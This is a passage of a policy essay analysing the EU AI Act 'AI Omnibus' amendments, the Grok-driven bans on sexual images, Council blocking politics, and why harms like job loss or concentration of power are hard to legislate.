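The AI Omnibus is the best evidence of what legislators are willing to change. They widened the Act with two bans on sexual images and gave the AI Office more power over AI systems, but added no uses to Annex III. They also delayed the high-risk duties, narrowed the meaning of a safety component, moved machinery to a separate law and softened the AI literacy duty. The European Union justified most of these reductions by citing compliance costs and missing standards.

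The bans came from the Grok scandal and a threat by France, Germany, Spain and Slovakia to block the member states' common position, rather than from the Act's own review process. Those four countries have about 46% of the EU's population, and in the Council four states with more than 35% can block a proposal. The Commission's first yearly report identified the same gap, but the matter was already settled when it was published, almost two months after the European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March.

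Legislators can therefore widen the Act quickly when a harm is visible, the victims are easy to identify and few companies will defend the product. Job loss and concentration of power would be much harder to add. They develop slowly, people disagree about how much is acceptable, and the companies that benefit include some of Europe's largest employers. Governments also want their own economies to adopt AI, which gives them a reason to resist rules that would slow adoption.

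A wider law is still possible. Large layoffs that employers openly attributed to AI, or a foreign supplier suddenly cutting off a country's hospitals, could build political support for one as quickly as the Grok scandal did for the image bans. But a law written in response to a scandal tends to address only that scandal, and the image bans did not even cover all the pictures that caused the outrage.
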